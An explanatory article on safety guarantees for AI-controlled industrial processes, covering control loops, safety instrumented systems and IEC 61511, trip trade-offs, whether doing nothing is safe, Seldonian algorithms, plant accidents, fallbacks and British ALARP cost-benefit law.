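# Safety guarantees for AI-controlled industrial processes and what they cost in performance

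## How an industrial plant is controlled and shut down

Industrial process control uses instruments, computers and valves to hold a plant's temperatures, pressures, flows and levels at chosen values. Refineries, chemical works, gas plants and the cooling systems of large buildings all depend on it. AI systems now recommend operating conditions in some of these plants and set them in others. Their appeal is economic, because a plant that runs slightly hotter, or with slightly less cooling, often makes more product or uses less energy. The same change can bring the plant closer to the point where a vessel bursts or a reaction runs away. The people responsible for a plant therefore want a guarantee, which is a claim that a stated limit will hold, always or with at least a stated probability, under stated assumptions.

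A safety guarantee usually reduces performance somewhat, and engineers disagree about the best way to make a plant safe. Some would add a penalty for danger to the controller's objective. Others would prove the controller safe before it acts, put safeguards around an unproven AI, or leave the decisions to human operators. All four proposals build on equipment that plants already have.

### From sensor to valve

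Some chemical reactors are stirred vessels in which the reaction gives off heat, and cooling water runs through a jacket around the vessel. A sensor measures the temperature inside and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint, which is the target temperature, and calculates how far to open the cooling-water valve. The valve moves, the temperature responds, and the sensor takes another reading. This circuit is called a control loop, and a large plant has hundreds of them.

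Most loops use a simple rule, the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). If e is the gap between reading and setpoint, the valve opening is

K₁·e + K₂·(sum of e over time) + K₃·(rate of change of e).

The first term responds to the current gap between the temperature and the setpoint. The second removes a small gap that persists, and the third damps the response when the temperature is changing quickly. An engineer tunes the three constants K. Even a well-tuned loop will hold the reactor at a dangerous temperature if the setpoint is dangerous, because the rule includes no test of the setpoint.

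Control loops get their setpoints from higher layers of the control system. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes the usual hierarchy. The regulatory layer at the bottom consists of loops and valves and acts within seconds. The supervisory layer above it coordinates many loops at once, usually by model predictive control. The top layer, real-time optimisation, makes the economic decisions about setpoints every few hours or days.

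In the notation of *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the top layer minimises a cost J(u, d) subject to φ(u, d) ≤ 0, where u represents what the plant can adjust and d represents disturbances such as a change in the feed. The constraints φ can include safety limits as well as limits on equipment and product quality. The calculation normally assumes that the plant has settled into a steady state. When disturbances arrive faster than the plant settles, the setpoints are out of date and the plant loses money, which is one reason for interest in faster, learned methods.

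The control loops must also be able to hold the setpoints they are given. Disturbances, noisy measurements and sluggish valves make the real temperature vary around its target, so a setpoint exactly on a limit will sometimes put the reactor over it. The usual remedy is to leave a margin between the operating point and the limit. *ARRTOC* (2023), from Imperial College London, presents an algorithm that looks for setpoints that remain good when the control layers miss them slightly. In some of its case studies, this improved objectives such as profit by as much as 50% over optimisation that ignored those layers. Because that baseline is naive, the result is not a general estimate of how much performance is lost to margins, but it does show that setpoints that are optimal on paper can be poor choices for running a plant.

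Human operators in chemical, petrochemical and refining plants mostly supervise an automatic process and follow written procedures when they intervene (*Bio-inspired metaheuristic optimization for hierarchical architecture design of industrial control systems*, 2026).

### Two ways to compute an action

Model predictive control repeatedly uses a forecast to choose the best control actions. For example, every minute the controller might take the latest measurements and use a mathematical model of the plant to predict the reactor temperature over the next hour for different sequences of valve movements. It picks the sequence with the lowest total penalty, typically the squared distance from the setpoint plus a penalty for large valve movements. The engineer writes the limits into the problem as constraints, such as a maximum predicted temperature at every step and a valve opening of no more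 than 100%. The controller carries out only the first movement, discards the rest and solves the problem again with new measurements. This repetition corrects many forecast errors because each calculation starts from the plant's measured state.

Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule that maps sensor readings to an action and is often a neural network. During training, the policy tries actions and receives a numerical reward after each one, such as the value of the product made minus the cost of energy. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. After training, choosing an action takes one quick evaluation of the policy, without solving an optimisation problem.

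The two methods need different knowledge of the plant. Model predictive control needs a model before it starts, which engineers derive from physics or fit to tests in which they move a valve and record what follows. Its constraints apply to the model's forecast, so they protect the plant only as well as the forecast matches it. Reinforcement learning can work without equations, but it needs experience of actions and their results, including bad results. Because learning by trial on a real plant could overheat a reactor, developers often train in a simulator or on past operating records. A simulator is also a model, with errors that the policy can learn to exploit, and operating records contain few examples of conditions that operators avoid. The methods overlap, since some model predictive controllers use learned models and some reinforcement-learning systems use a model to plan ahead.

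### Three roles for AI

*Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* notes that machine learning can support any layer of this hierarchy or replace one, for instance by supplying setpoints instead of the real-time optimiser. The most important factor for safety is how much lies between an AI system's output and the process.

In advisory use, the AI recommends a change and an operator decides whether to make it. A bad recommendation does harm only if the operator accepts it. Relying on an operator makes control slower, since a person can weigh a few recommendations an hour but not one every second.

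An AI can choose setpoints in closed-loop control, so its output reaches the plant without a person approving each change. The ordinary control loops still move the valves. Engineers can restrict the setpoints to a fixed range and limit how fast they change. If the AI stops working, the loops can continue with the last accepted setpoints.

An AI that moves valves directly replaces the control loop. It can respond faster and coordinate valves in ways that separate loops cannot, but a wrong output affects the process immediately, and if the output freezes, nothing corrects the temperature. HSE, the British workplace-safety regulator, describes supporting operators as the normal use of expert systems. It treats direct control by an expert or learning system as novel and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks. HSE wrote this guidance when parts of the main functional-safety standard were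 still in draft, so it is poor evidence of what plants do today.

### The safety instrumented system

A hazardous plant normally has a safety instrumented system, regardless of what computes its setpoints. This system consists of separate sensors, logic and valves that detect a hazardous condition and shut down all or part of the process. On the reactor, it might have its own temperature sensors, a dedicated computer (the logic solver) and a shut-off valve in the feed line. The designer sets a fixed trip point above the normal operating range. When the temperature reaches it, the logic solver cuts the power that holds the valve open, and a spring closes the valve. HSE recommends this fail-safe arrangement because a loss of power or compressed air then also causes a shutdown.

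Such an automatic shutdown is called a trip. It is meant to bring the plant to a safe state, in which it can remain without causing harm. The governing standard for the process industries is IEC 61511. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003) reproduces the first edition, and a second edition, listed on HSE's *Functional safety* page, has since replaced it. Under the 2003 text, the process normally stays in the safe state until someone initiates a reset, so a reactor does not restart on its own when the temperature drops.

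Closing a valve is a passive action, but some hazards require active ones, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that stops the reaction, and these work only while power, water or air is available. Reactions that release heat are especially hard to shut down safely because material already in the vessel can keep reacting after the feed stops. According to the standard, some safe states require continuous control. Shutdown and start-up can also cause accidents.

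The safety system is of little use if a fault that upsets the control system also disables the safety system. Suppose both systems rely on one temperature sensor, and it sticks at a low reading. The control loop reduces the cooling, the reactor heats up, and the safety system does not detect the rise. IEC 61511 restricts such sharing unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

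The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) lists the reasons for keeping the safety system separate from the control system. Separation reduces failures common to both systems and makes the safety system easier to check and harder to reach in a cyberattack. It also lets engineers change the control system freely, which they do far more often than they change the safety system. This may be the most practical advantage for AI, because a team can retrain a controller without having the shutdown logic approved again, provided that the new controller does not create hazards that the original analysis left out.

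Plants separate their control and safety systems to different degrees. In an air-gapped design, the two systems have no connection and often come from different suppliers. An interfaced design adds a simple data link, and an integrated design puts separate logic solvers on a common network. In the least separated design, one logic solver runs both control and safety functions. The 61508 Association found in 2017 that integrated systems were increasingly common and shared logic solvers were still few.

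Because the safety system is separate, IEC 61511 allows an ordinary control system that does not meet the standard's requirements, but limits how much analysts can rely on it. They may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or roughly one failure in eleven years, and may not claim that the system reduces a risk by a factor of ten or more. These limits apply to both conventional control loops and neural networks. HSE goes further and advises analysts to treat control-system failure as a cause of accidents rather than count the control system as a protection.

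### How reliable the shutdown has to be

A demand occurs when the process reaches the point where the safety instrumented system must act. Demands are rare in most designs. *Functional safety* (2015), a French paper on reliability methods, puts the common range between one in 10 years and one in 1,000 years. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails to act when it must. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) gives it as a sum of three parts, for the sensors, the logic solver and the final elements, which are usually valves. A reliable logic solver therefore cannot make up for a valve that sticks, and HSE describes actuators, the devices that move the valves, as frequently the most unreliable part.

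The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, each covering a tenfold band.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

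Level 4 is rare in the process industries. The standard directs designers to avoid it where practicable and to consider a safer process or more layers of protection instead.

If the reactor overheats to its trip point once in ten years, and a level 2 function fails on one demand in 200, the temperature passes the trip point with no shutdown about once in 2,000 years. If the controller drove the reactor to its trip point every year, this would happen about once in 200 years with the same safety system. Estimating the accident rate therefore requires both the integrity level and the frequency of demands, which depends on the controller. When demands come more often than once a year, engineers normally use dangerous failures per hour instead of the bands above.

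### Missed trips and spurious trips

A safety system can also shut down a plant when there is no real danger, for example because a sensor wrongly reads high. This is called a spurious trip. Functional-safety standards class the underlying fault as a safe failure, but the trip can still cause harm. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, points out that frequent false trips reduce production, require people to investigate and restart the plant, with chances for error each time, and wear down operators' trust until someone bypasses the function. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, add that shutdown and start-up put stress on equipment. Plants therefore measure availability, the share of time they can produce, as well as safety. IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate. Lundteigen (2007) presents a method from the Norwegian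 oil and gas industry that calculates lost production alongside the chance of a missed trip.

With a single sensor, avoiding missed trips conflicts with avoiding false ones. Adding a second sensor and tripping when either one reads high makes a missed trip less likely and a false one more likely. Requiring both to read high does the reverse. The common compromise is two-out-of-three voting, in which three sensors measure the same temperature and the system trips when at least two are above the trip point. One sensor stuck at a normal reading cannot prevent a trip, because the other two can still trigger one, and one sensor stuck high cannot cause a trip alone. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a textbook, explains that if one sensor is stuck at a normal reading, the system trips only when both of the others read high, and if one is stuck high, it trips when either of the others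 does.

Ye's formulas put numbers on the trade. Let λ be the rate at which one sensor fails in a given way, T the time between the tests that reveal hidden faults, R the time needed to repair a sensor that has failed high, and β the share of failures that strike all the sensors together, for instance because the same technician miscalibrated them. For two-out-of-three voting,

chance of a missed trip on demand = ((1 − β)λT)² + βλT/2

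spurious trips per year = 6((1 − β)λ)²R + βλ.

This example uses invented round values. Each sensor sticks at a normal reading once in 50 years and fails high equally often (λ = 0.02 a year for both), tests are yearly, repairs take three days and β is 10%. The chance of a missed trip is then 0.018² + 0.001, or about 0.0013, and the spurious trip rate is about 0.002 a year. The same source gives the other arrangements.

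| Arrangement of sensors | Chance of a missed trip on demand | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.010 | one in 50 years |
| Two sensors, either one trips | 0.0011 | one in 25 years |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.020 | one in 500 years |
| Three sensors, any two trip | 0.0013 | one in 500 years |

A simplified formula in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) also gives 0.0011 for the either-one arrangement. The figures cover only the sensors; the logic solver and valves add to both columns.

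A large plant may have 200 such functions. If each one has a single sensor and trips falsely once in 50 years, the plant will have about four false trips a year. The either-one arrangement raises that to eight a year, while two-out-of-three voting lowers it to one every two and a half years. Two-out-of-three voting gives nearly all the protection of the either-one arrangement with a twentieth of its false trips.

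Shared-cause failures, the β term, account for 0.001 of the 0.0013 chance of a missed trip, and adding a fourth or fifth identical sensor would not reduce that term. Using different types of sensor, separate cabling and separate maintenance would help more. Voting also doesn't prevent trips that the controller causes by letting the temperature reach the trip point, because these are real demands that all three sensors will correctly detect.

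## Whether a controller that does nothing is safe

One argument for treating safety as a limit, and performance as a goal to pursue within that limit, has five steps and starts from a controller that does nothing.

1. A plant is safe as long as certain bad events, such as an explosion or a toxic release, do not happen.
2. A controller that leaves the plant idle causes none of these events, so it is safe.
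3. No controller can do better than that on safety. If engineers ranked controllers by safety alone, the idle one would come first or tie for first, although it produces nothing.
4. Ranking useful controllers therefore requires a measure of performance as well.
5. Safety should be a condition that every acceptable controller meets, and performance should decide between the controllers that meet it.

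The designer chooses the controller π that maximises expected earnings J(π) subject to R(π) ≤ r, where R(π) is the chance of harm in a year and r is the highest chance the designer will accept.

Step 5 doesn't follow from the other four. They show that a designer must consider both safety and performance, but a single score such as J(π) − λR(π), where λ is the weight given to harm, also considers both. The idle controller scores zero on it, and any controller whose performance exceeds its weighted risk scores higher. Step 5 needs the further premise that some harms are unacceptable whatever the gain in performance, or that nobody can set λ reliably. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives similar reasons for not treating safety as one more reward term: a violation may be rare but catastrophic, it may be unacceptable even during training, and it may not fit into a smooth numerical penalty.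 *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) adds that too large a penalty can stop a learning controller from exploring, while too small a one can lead to hazardous behaviour. These arguments are about penalties and don't depend on the idle controller.

The claim that idleness is safe appears most plainly in writing about software. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), from the programming newsletter Computer Things, states that a system satisfies all safety properties if it "just sits there and does nothing". Some writers on AI control make the complementary point that safety has no value without a useful function. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), which sets out a research programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, holds that a system's safety matters only if the system is an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives.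 *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) observes that safety is never the primary function of a new system. People build cars to travel, and need them to be safe because travel can go wrong.

Experiments with learned controllers show that a safety score can mislead on its own. *SB-TRPO* (2025) presents a training method for hard safety constraints and compares it with earlier methods on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks. Methods with a higher probability of safe behaviour generally earned much less reward. On some of the harder tasks, several of the safer methods earned mostly negative rewards, so a ranking by safety would have favoured controllers that failed at the task. The paper therefore compares reward only among methods that were safe at least half the time, and safety only among methods with positive reward. Its claim that the new method does best depends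 on those thresholds, and a chemical plant would need a far stricter safety threshold. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks.

### An example reactor

A hypothetical reactor illustrates the trade-off. Its safety instrumented system trips when the temperature reaches 200 °C. Each hour's peak temperature is independent and normally distributed around the setpoint, with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The reactor earns €10,000 an hour at a setpoint of 190 °C and €100 an hour more for each extra degree. A trip costs €240,000, equal to 24 hours of production at 190 °C, and the reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

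At setpoint s, the chance of a trip in any one hour is 1 − Φ((200 − s)/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Setpoint | Chance of a trip in an hour | Average time between trips | Hourly earnings before the cost of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0 | no trips | €0 |
| 190 °C | 0.0000003 | about 400 years | €10,000 |
| 192 °C | 0.00003 | 3.6 years | €10,200 |
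| 194 °C | 0.0013 | one month | €10,400 |
| 196 °C | 0.023 | 44 hours | €10,600 |

A ranking by trips alone would put a shut-down reactor above one running at 190 °C, which trips once in 400 years. Few owners would care about that difference, but shutting down costs them €10,000 an hour. The reactor earns the most per hour at 196 °C, though it trips about every two days there. A limit of one trip a year rules out 194 °C and allows 192 °C, where the reactor earns more than at 190 °C.

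The example makes two assumptions that may not hold for real reactors. It assumes that hours are independent, so a hot hour doesn't make the next one more likely to be hot, but a partly blocked cooling pipe would heat the reactor for many hours in a row. It also assumes that the shut-down reactor is harmless, which is step 2 of the argument.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish precisely between avoiding bad events and achieving good ones. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) sought to prove properties of programs that run several processes at once, because their steps can occur in too many different orders to test them all. He separated safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen.

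Lamport's main example is a buffer that holds at most b messages, with a producer that puts messages in and a consumer that takes them out. The safety property is 0 ≤ n ≤ b, where n is the number of messages in the buffer. He proves it by invariance, showing that an assertion is true at the start and that no single step by either process can make it false. If neither process ever takes a step, only the starting state needs checking, and the program satisfies the property because the buffer stays empty.

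Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both ideas exact. An execution is an infinite sequence of states, and a property P is a set of executions. Their definitions are:

- P is a safety property if, for every execution σ outside P, there is a point i such that no continuation of the first i states of σ belongs to P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that belongs to P.

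"The temperature never reaches 200 °C" is a safety property, because nothing that happens after a violation can undo it. "The reactor eventually completes a batch" is a liveness property, because a reactor that has been idle for ten years could still complete a batch tomorrow.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every execution except those in P̄ but not in P. P̄ and L share exactly the executions in P, and the proof shows that L is a liveness property. For example, suppose an engineer requires the reactor to complete a batch and stay below 200 °C until it does. The safety part forbids reaching 200 °C before the batch is complete, and the liveness part requires the reactor to complete a batch eventually. The idle reactor satisfies the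 safety part but fails the liveness part.

Safety in the formal sense matches industrial safety only loosely. *Session 9 Liveness*, a more recent tutorial by Lamport, uses mutual exclusion as the standard example of a safety property. This is the rule that two processes must never be in their critical sections at the same time, and an algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section satisfies it trivially. But the tutorial also shows that adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. A billion-year record is enough to show that a program did not end within a billion years, though no finite record can show that it will never end.

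By this definition, "cooling water flows within 30 seconds of a high-temperature alarm" is a safety property, and a controller that does nothing violates it. "The plant makes 100 tonnes by Friday" is also a safety property, although missing that target may endanger nobody. Computer Things itself lists response-time limits among safety properties, so its claim about idle systems is too broad even for software.

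Liveness is also a poor measure of performance. A reactor satisfies "always completes another batch eventually" even if each batch takes a century. Plant owners care about earnings per hour, which the formal distinction between safety and liveness doesn't account for.

Software and plants differ most in what happens after the controller stops. Alpern and Schneider model a terminated program as repeating its final state forever. This is reasonable for software, because variables keep their values until an instruction changes them. In a chemical reactor, however, heat and pressure can keep building while the controller does nothing. Step 2 of the argument therefore needs a description of what the equipment does after the controller stops.

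### Algorithms that may return no solution

Philip Thomas and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2019, gave doing nothing a formal place in machine learning. They proposed a class of methods called Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The user defines a function g that is positive for unacceptable solutions, and picks a small probability δ. Given data D, the algorithm a must satisfy

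Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

A common design splits the data in two. The algorithm uses one part to find a candidate that performs well and the other to calculate a high-confidence upper bound on g for that candidate. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", which the framework always counts as acceptable.

Suppose the engineers of the example reactor want to raise the setpoint to 192 °C, but only if they can be 95% confident that the reactor will trip no more than once per 10,000 hours on average. If the chance of a trip were exactly 1 in 10,000 each hour, the reactor would run for n hours without a trip with probability (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. This falls to 5% at about 30,000 hours, so the engineers need about 3.4 years of trip-free operation at 192 °C to pass the test. With one year of data, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found",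 even though the true rate, which the engineers do not know, is about one trip in 31,600 hours and meets their requirement.

The engineers could get an answer much sooner by assuming that the peaks follow a normal distribution and estimating its mean and spread from a few hundred hours of data. But their confidence would then depend on the distribution's shape near 200 °C, where they have almost no observations.

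An algorithm that returned "No Solution Found" for every set of data would satisfy the safety inequality. People who evaluate Seldonian algorithms therefore also need to measure how often an algorithm returns a solution and how good the solution is. As with the do-nothing controller, usefulness has to be measured separately from safety.

Returning "No Solution Found" is harmless if the only consequence is that a prediction isn't made. Insulin dosing, one of the applications in the 2019 paper, is different because a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no new dosing rule still needs insulin. They have to stay on an existing rule, and their safety then depends on how good that rule is. The same applies to a reactor that is already running when the algorithm returns no setpoint.

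### Harm compared with doing nothing

ARIA's programme uses doing nothing as a baseline. Dalrymple's example of a safety specification is an upper bound on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have escaped harm if the AI had done nothing. Ammann keeps this baseline in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, which refers to harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual".

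Let u stand for everything the designer does not know, such as the weather or the moment a pump will fail. The specification compares the same u with and without the AI's actions:

Pr(harm with the AI, and no harm if the AI did nothing) ≤ p.

An injury does not count against the AI if it would also have happened had the AI done nothing. The AI also gets no credit for injuries it prevents. An idle AI scores exactly zero, because the baseline is itself an idle AI. The purpose is sensible, since a controller's designer should not be held responsible for harm the controller did not cause, such as injuries from an earthquake.

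When an AI controller is judged by the harm it adds compared with doing nothing, the result depends heavily on what "doing nothing" means. Suppose a reactor's cooling pump fails once in 1,000 days, and every failure ends in an explosion if the valves stay where they are. An AI controller responds correctly to half the failures, so the reactor explodes about once in 2,000 days. If doing nothing means leaving the valves alone, none of these explosions count against the AI, because each would have happened anyway, and the AI meets the strictest possible limit. If it means leaving the old controller in charge, and that controller would have caught every failure, all the explosions count and the AI fails badly.

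Neither version of the thesis requires a designer to choose a poor baseline, since both give the specification only as an example. Dalrymple also asks for a backup policy, with stronger guarantees and lower performance, that takes over when the system cannot verify the main policy. This backup would be unnecessary if stopping were always enough to keep the process safe.

Pandya and Bland (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, make a similar objection to the safeguards on AI systems in general. Most of these safeguards flag a risky output and the system then refuses to act, which is not always safe. Pandya and Bland propose a safeguard that predicts trouble and replaces a risky action with a safe one, and they tested it in simulated driving and online commerce. A driver in the middle of a bend cannot refuse to steer, and the controllers of some industrial processes are in the same position.

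### Shutting down

For some systems, stopping is safe. Winther and Fredriksen cite railway signalling, in which the signals go to "stop" when the system detects a failure. A stationary train on level track stays where it is. A nuclear reactor also has a trip system, but its fuel continues to produce heat after the reactor shuts down.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake triggered the automatic shutdown of the three operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The control rods stopped the chain reactions, but the radioactive products of earlier fission kept decaying and releasing heat, which cannot be switched off. This decay heat starts at roughly 6% of a reactor's full thermal power and falls to about 0.5% after a day. Unit 1 had a thermal power of 1,380 megawatts, so after a day it was still producing about 7 megawatts, enough to boil away about ten tonnes of water an hour.

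Emergency diesel generators powered the cooling until the tsunami flooded them and much of the electrical equipment. The fuel in all three reactors overheated and melted. The official investigations, including the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report, found that the shutdown worked but that the reactors lost the cooling they still needed after it.

Unit 1 also shows how a fail-safe device can fail into an unsafe state. Its isolation condenser was designed to cool the reactor without a pump by turning steam back into water. The Japanese government's investigation committee found that the loss of control power triggered logic that closes the condenser's isolation valves. Closing them is the right response to a broken pipe, because it stops radioactive steam from escaping, but that day the valves had to be open to cool the reactor. The common rule of moving each valve to its safe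 position when power fails works only if one position is safe for every hazard.

A chemical reaction can present the same problem without radioactivity. On 19 December 2007, a reactor at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, lost adequate cooling during a heat-producing reaction while making a batch of petrol additive. The pressure burst the vessel about ten minutes after the operator reported a cooling problem, and the explosion killed four people and injured 32. The US Chemical Safety Board found that a single failure could disable the cooling system, which had no backup. It also found a second reaction that starts near 200 °C and releases even more heat.

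T2's batch process had no feed to cut off because the material was already in the vessel. If a controller had stopped sending commands, the reaction would have kept heating itself. The operators needed working cooling or a relief system large enough to vent the pressure in time, and the CSB found that the relief system was also inadequate.

### Starting up again

A plant that shuts down usually has to start again, and start-up has its own risks. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a distillation tower after maintenance. According to the CSB's investigation, they pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The level instrument showed a falling level as the tower filled, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed into a vent system that released it to the open air, where it ignited.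 The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

The CSB has repeated an estimate from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, that process safety incidents are five times more frequent during start-up than in normal operation. This industry-wide figure is a poor guide to any one plant, but there are good reasons to expect a higher rate during start-up. Levels and temperatures move through ranges that the plant normally avoids, instruments may be operating outside their accurate range, and operators often run control loops by hand. An AI controller trained on records of steady production will have had few examples of start-up to learn from.

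A trip carries its own risk because the plant must then be restarted. The example reactor trips and restarts about 12 times a year at a setpoint of 194 °C, but only about once in 3.6 years at 192 °C. Safeguards that shut the plant down whenever an AI's action is doubtful remove some of the risk of running the plant but add the risk of restarting it, so a safety comparison should add up both.

### Freezing the last output

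Doing nothing can also mean leaving every valve where it was, as a control system may do when a computer stops or a data link drops. Whether this is safe depends on the process. In a reactor, both the heat from the reaction and the heat lost through the cooling jacket rise with temperature. Let x be a small deviation from the temperature at which the two balance. Then

dx/dt = (g − c)x,

where g is the extra heating for each degree of deviation and c is the extra cooling, both divided by the heat capacity of the vessel's contents. If c is larger than g, the deviation shrinks by itself and a frozen valve may be tolerable for a while. If g is larger, the deviation grows exponentially.

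Suppose the deviation from the balance point in such a reactor doubles every ten minutes. If the valves stop moving when the reactor is at 193 °C, 1 °C above its balance point, the deviation grows to 8 °C in half an hour and the reactor reaches 200 °C. Under normal control the same reactor can run for years, because the controller corrects each small deviation as it appears.

An AI that only chooses setpoints is much easier to freeze safely, because the control loops keep tracking the last accepted setpoint. That setpoint can still gradually become unsafe as the feed changes. For example, a temperature that suited yesterday's feed may be too hot for today's. A frozen setpoint therefore needs to expire or move to a more cautious value.

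### Returning control to the old controller

A plant that has recently adopted AI usually still has its previous controller, and giving control back to it is one form of doing nothing. The old controller's long record suggests that this is safe, but only under conditions like those in which it used to operate.

Suppose the peak temperature in the example reactor has a standard deviation of 2 °C under the AI and 4 °C under the old controller. At a setpoint of 192 °C, the reactor trips about once every 3.6 years under the AI. If the old controller takes over at the same setpoint, the trip temperature of 200 °C is only two standard deviations away, and the reactor trips about every 44 hours. To match the AI's trip rate, the old controller would have to run at 184 °C. The plant therefore has to lower the setpoint during the handover, and the old controller has to avoid a trip while the temperature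 comes down.

Winther and Fredriksen set out what designers must show when a plant has no separate safety function and relies on the old controller for safety. A monitor must detect that the plant has left its defined bounds and transfer control to the old controller before the plant enters an unsafe state. The old controller must be able to avoid an unsafe state from the point where it takes over. Neither the AI nor the monitor may cause the old controller to fail.

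If an ordinary PID controller runs on standby with a target of 190 °C while the AI holds the reactor at 192 °C, its accumulated error grows by 2 degree-minutes every minute, or 2,880 in a day. When the standby controller takes over, this accumulated error can drive the cooling valve fully open. Overcooling may then slow the reaction so much that unreacted material builds up and later reacts all at once. Engineers who know about this problem can prevent it by making the standby controller's accumulated error follow the real valve position.

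### What a designer has to specify

"Stop if in doubt" is an incomplete instruction for a plant. The designer has to name a safe state for each hazard and each phase of operation, because the right valve position during a pipe break may be wrong during a loss of power. The designer must also provide a fallback, which is a sequence of actions that brings the plant to the safe state, and identify the power, water and instruments needed to reach that state and stay there. At Fukushima, the operating reactors shut down but then lost the power they needed for cooling.

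A usable specification might require that, from every condition in which the AI may operate the plant, the fallback keeps the plant within its limits, brings it to the safe state within a stated time, and holds it there as long as necessary with stated supplies. Methods for proving that a fallback meets such a specification involve finding invariant sets, which are regions of operation that a plant can always remain inside.

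Ordinary operating records provide little evidence that a fallback works, because a year in which nobody used it doesn't show whether it would have worked. Computer Things gives the example of a phone that its owner should always be able to turn off, even if the owner never does. This requirement concerns what could happen at each moment, and is neither a safety nor a liveness property of a single execution. Engineers have to prove that the fallback works or test it from a range of starting conditions.

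A slower fallback also forces the plant to operate further from danger. Suppose a cooling fault in the example reactor raises the temperature by 0.5 °C a minute. The temperature rises 2 °C in the four minutes the monitor and valves need to respond, and another 3 °C before the extra cooling takes effect, so the fallback must begin by 195 °C. At a setpoint of 192 °C, normal variation alone takes the peak to 195 °C in about 7% of hours, so the fallback would interrupt production roughly every 15 hours. Lowering the setpoint to 187 °C would reduce these false starts to one every 3.6 years but would cost €500 an hour. Faster detection or stronger cooling would recover part of that money.

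## The case for pricing danger in the objective

Lowering the example reactor's setpoint to 187 °C gives up €500 an hour and avoids a false start about every 15 hours, so a designer who does it pays about €7,500 for each interruption avoided. A designer who declines values an interruption at less than that. People who favour incentives argue that every safety decision implies a price like this. No running plant has zero risk, so the owner could always give up a little more production to prevent a few more accidents. The price is the production lost per accident prevented at the point where the owner stops.

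An unstated price on danger can vary widely from one decision to the next. A site's operators might spend €10 million to prevent an injury in one unit but refuse to spend €10,000 to prevent one in the next. A penalty in the controller's objective applies the same price everywhere, and workers and inspectors can see it and dispute it. The British government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* similarly recommends wider use of explicit values for preventing deaths and other harms in public decisions. This would increase risk management in some areas and curb it where the benefits don't justify the costs.

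### Reasonable practicability in British law

British safety law already weighs risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it. Employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and may leave out a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) guidance *ALARP "at a glance"* traces this test to Edwards v. National Coal Board, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about the roof and sides of a mine road. HSE also accepts that nobody can eliminate the risk of an activity entirely without stopping the activity.

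As a formula, a measure is required when

C ≤ F × B,

where C is its cost, B is the money value of the harm it prevents and F is the proportion factor. An ordinary cost-benefit test has F = 1. HSE lists rules of thumb of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* uses the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The analysts expect one such explosion in 100,000 years, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values, including £1,336,800 for each death, eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. If that figure is multiplied by a factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000.

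The checklist lets a company count continuing production losses as part of the cost. Running the example reactor 1 °C cooler costs €876,000 a year, so on these figures the test would not require even one degree of extra margin to prevent such an explosion. That conclusion depends on the estimate of one explosion in 100,000 years, which no plant's own record could confirm. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more and expects companies to check how much their answer depends on them.

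The British test differs from a fixed penalty because the price rises with the danger. HSE holds that a greater risk justifies a larger proportion factor, although it has no formula for the increase. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, described how inspectors applied this at major-hazard sites. It divided risks into three bands: broadly acceptable, tolerable if ALARP, and intolerable. Companies had to reduce intolerable risks "almost irrespective of cost". For workers, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) set the lower limit of the intolerable band at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year. The current checklist still says that cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk or excuse a company from following established good practice.

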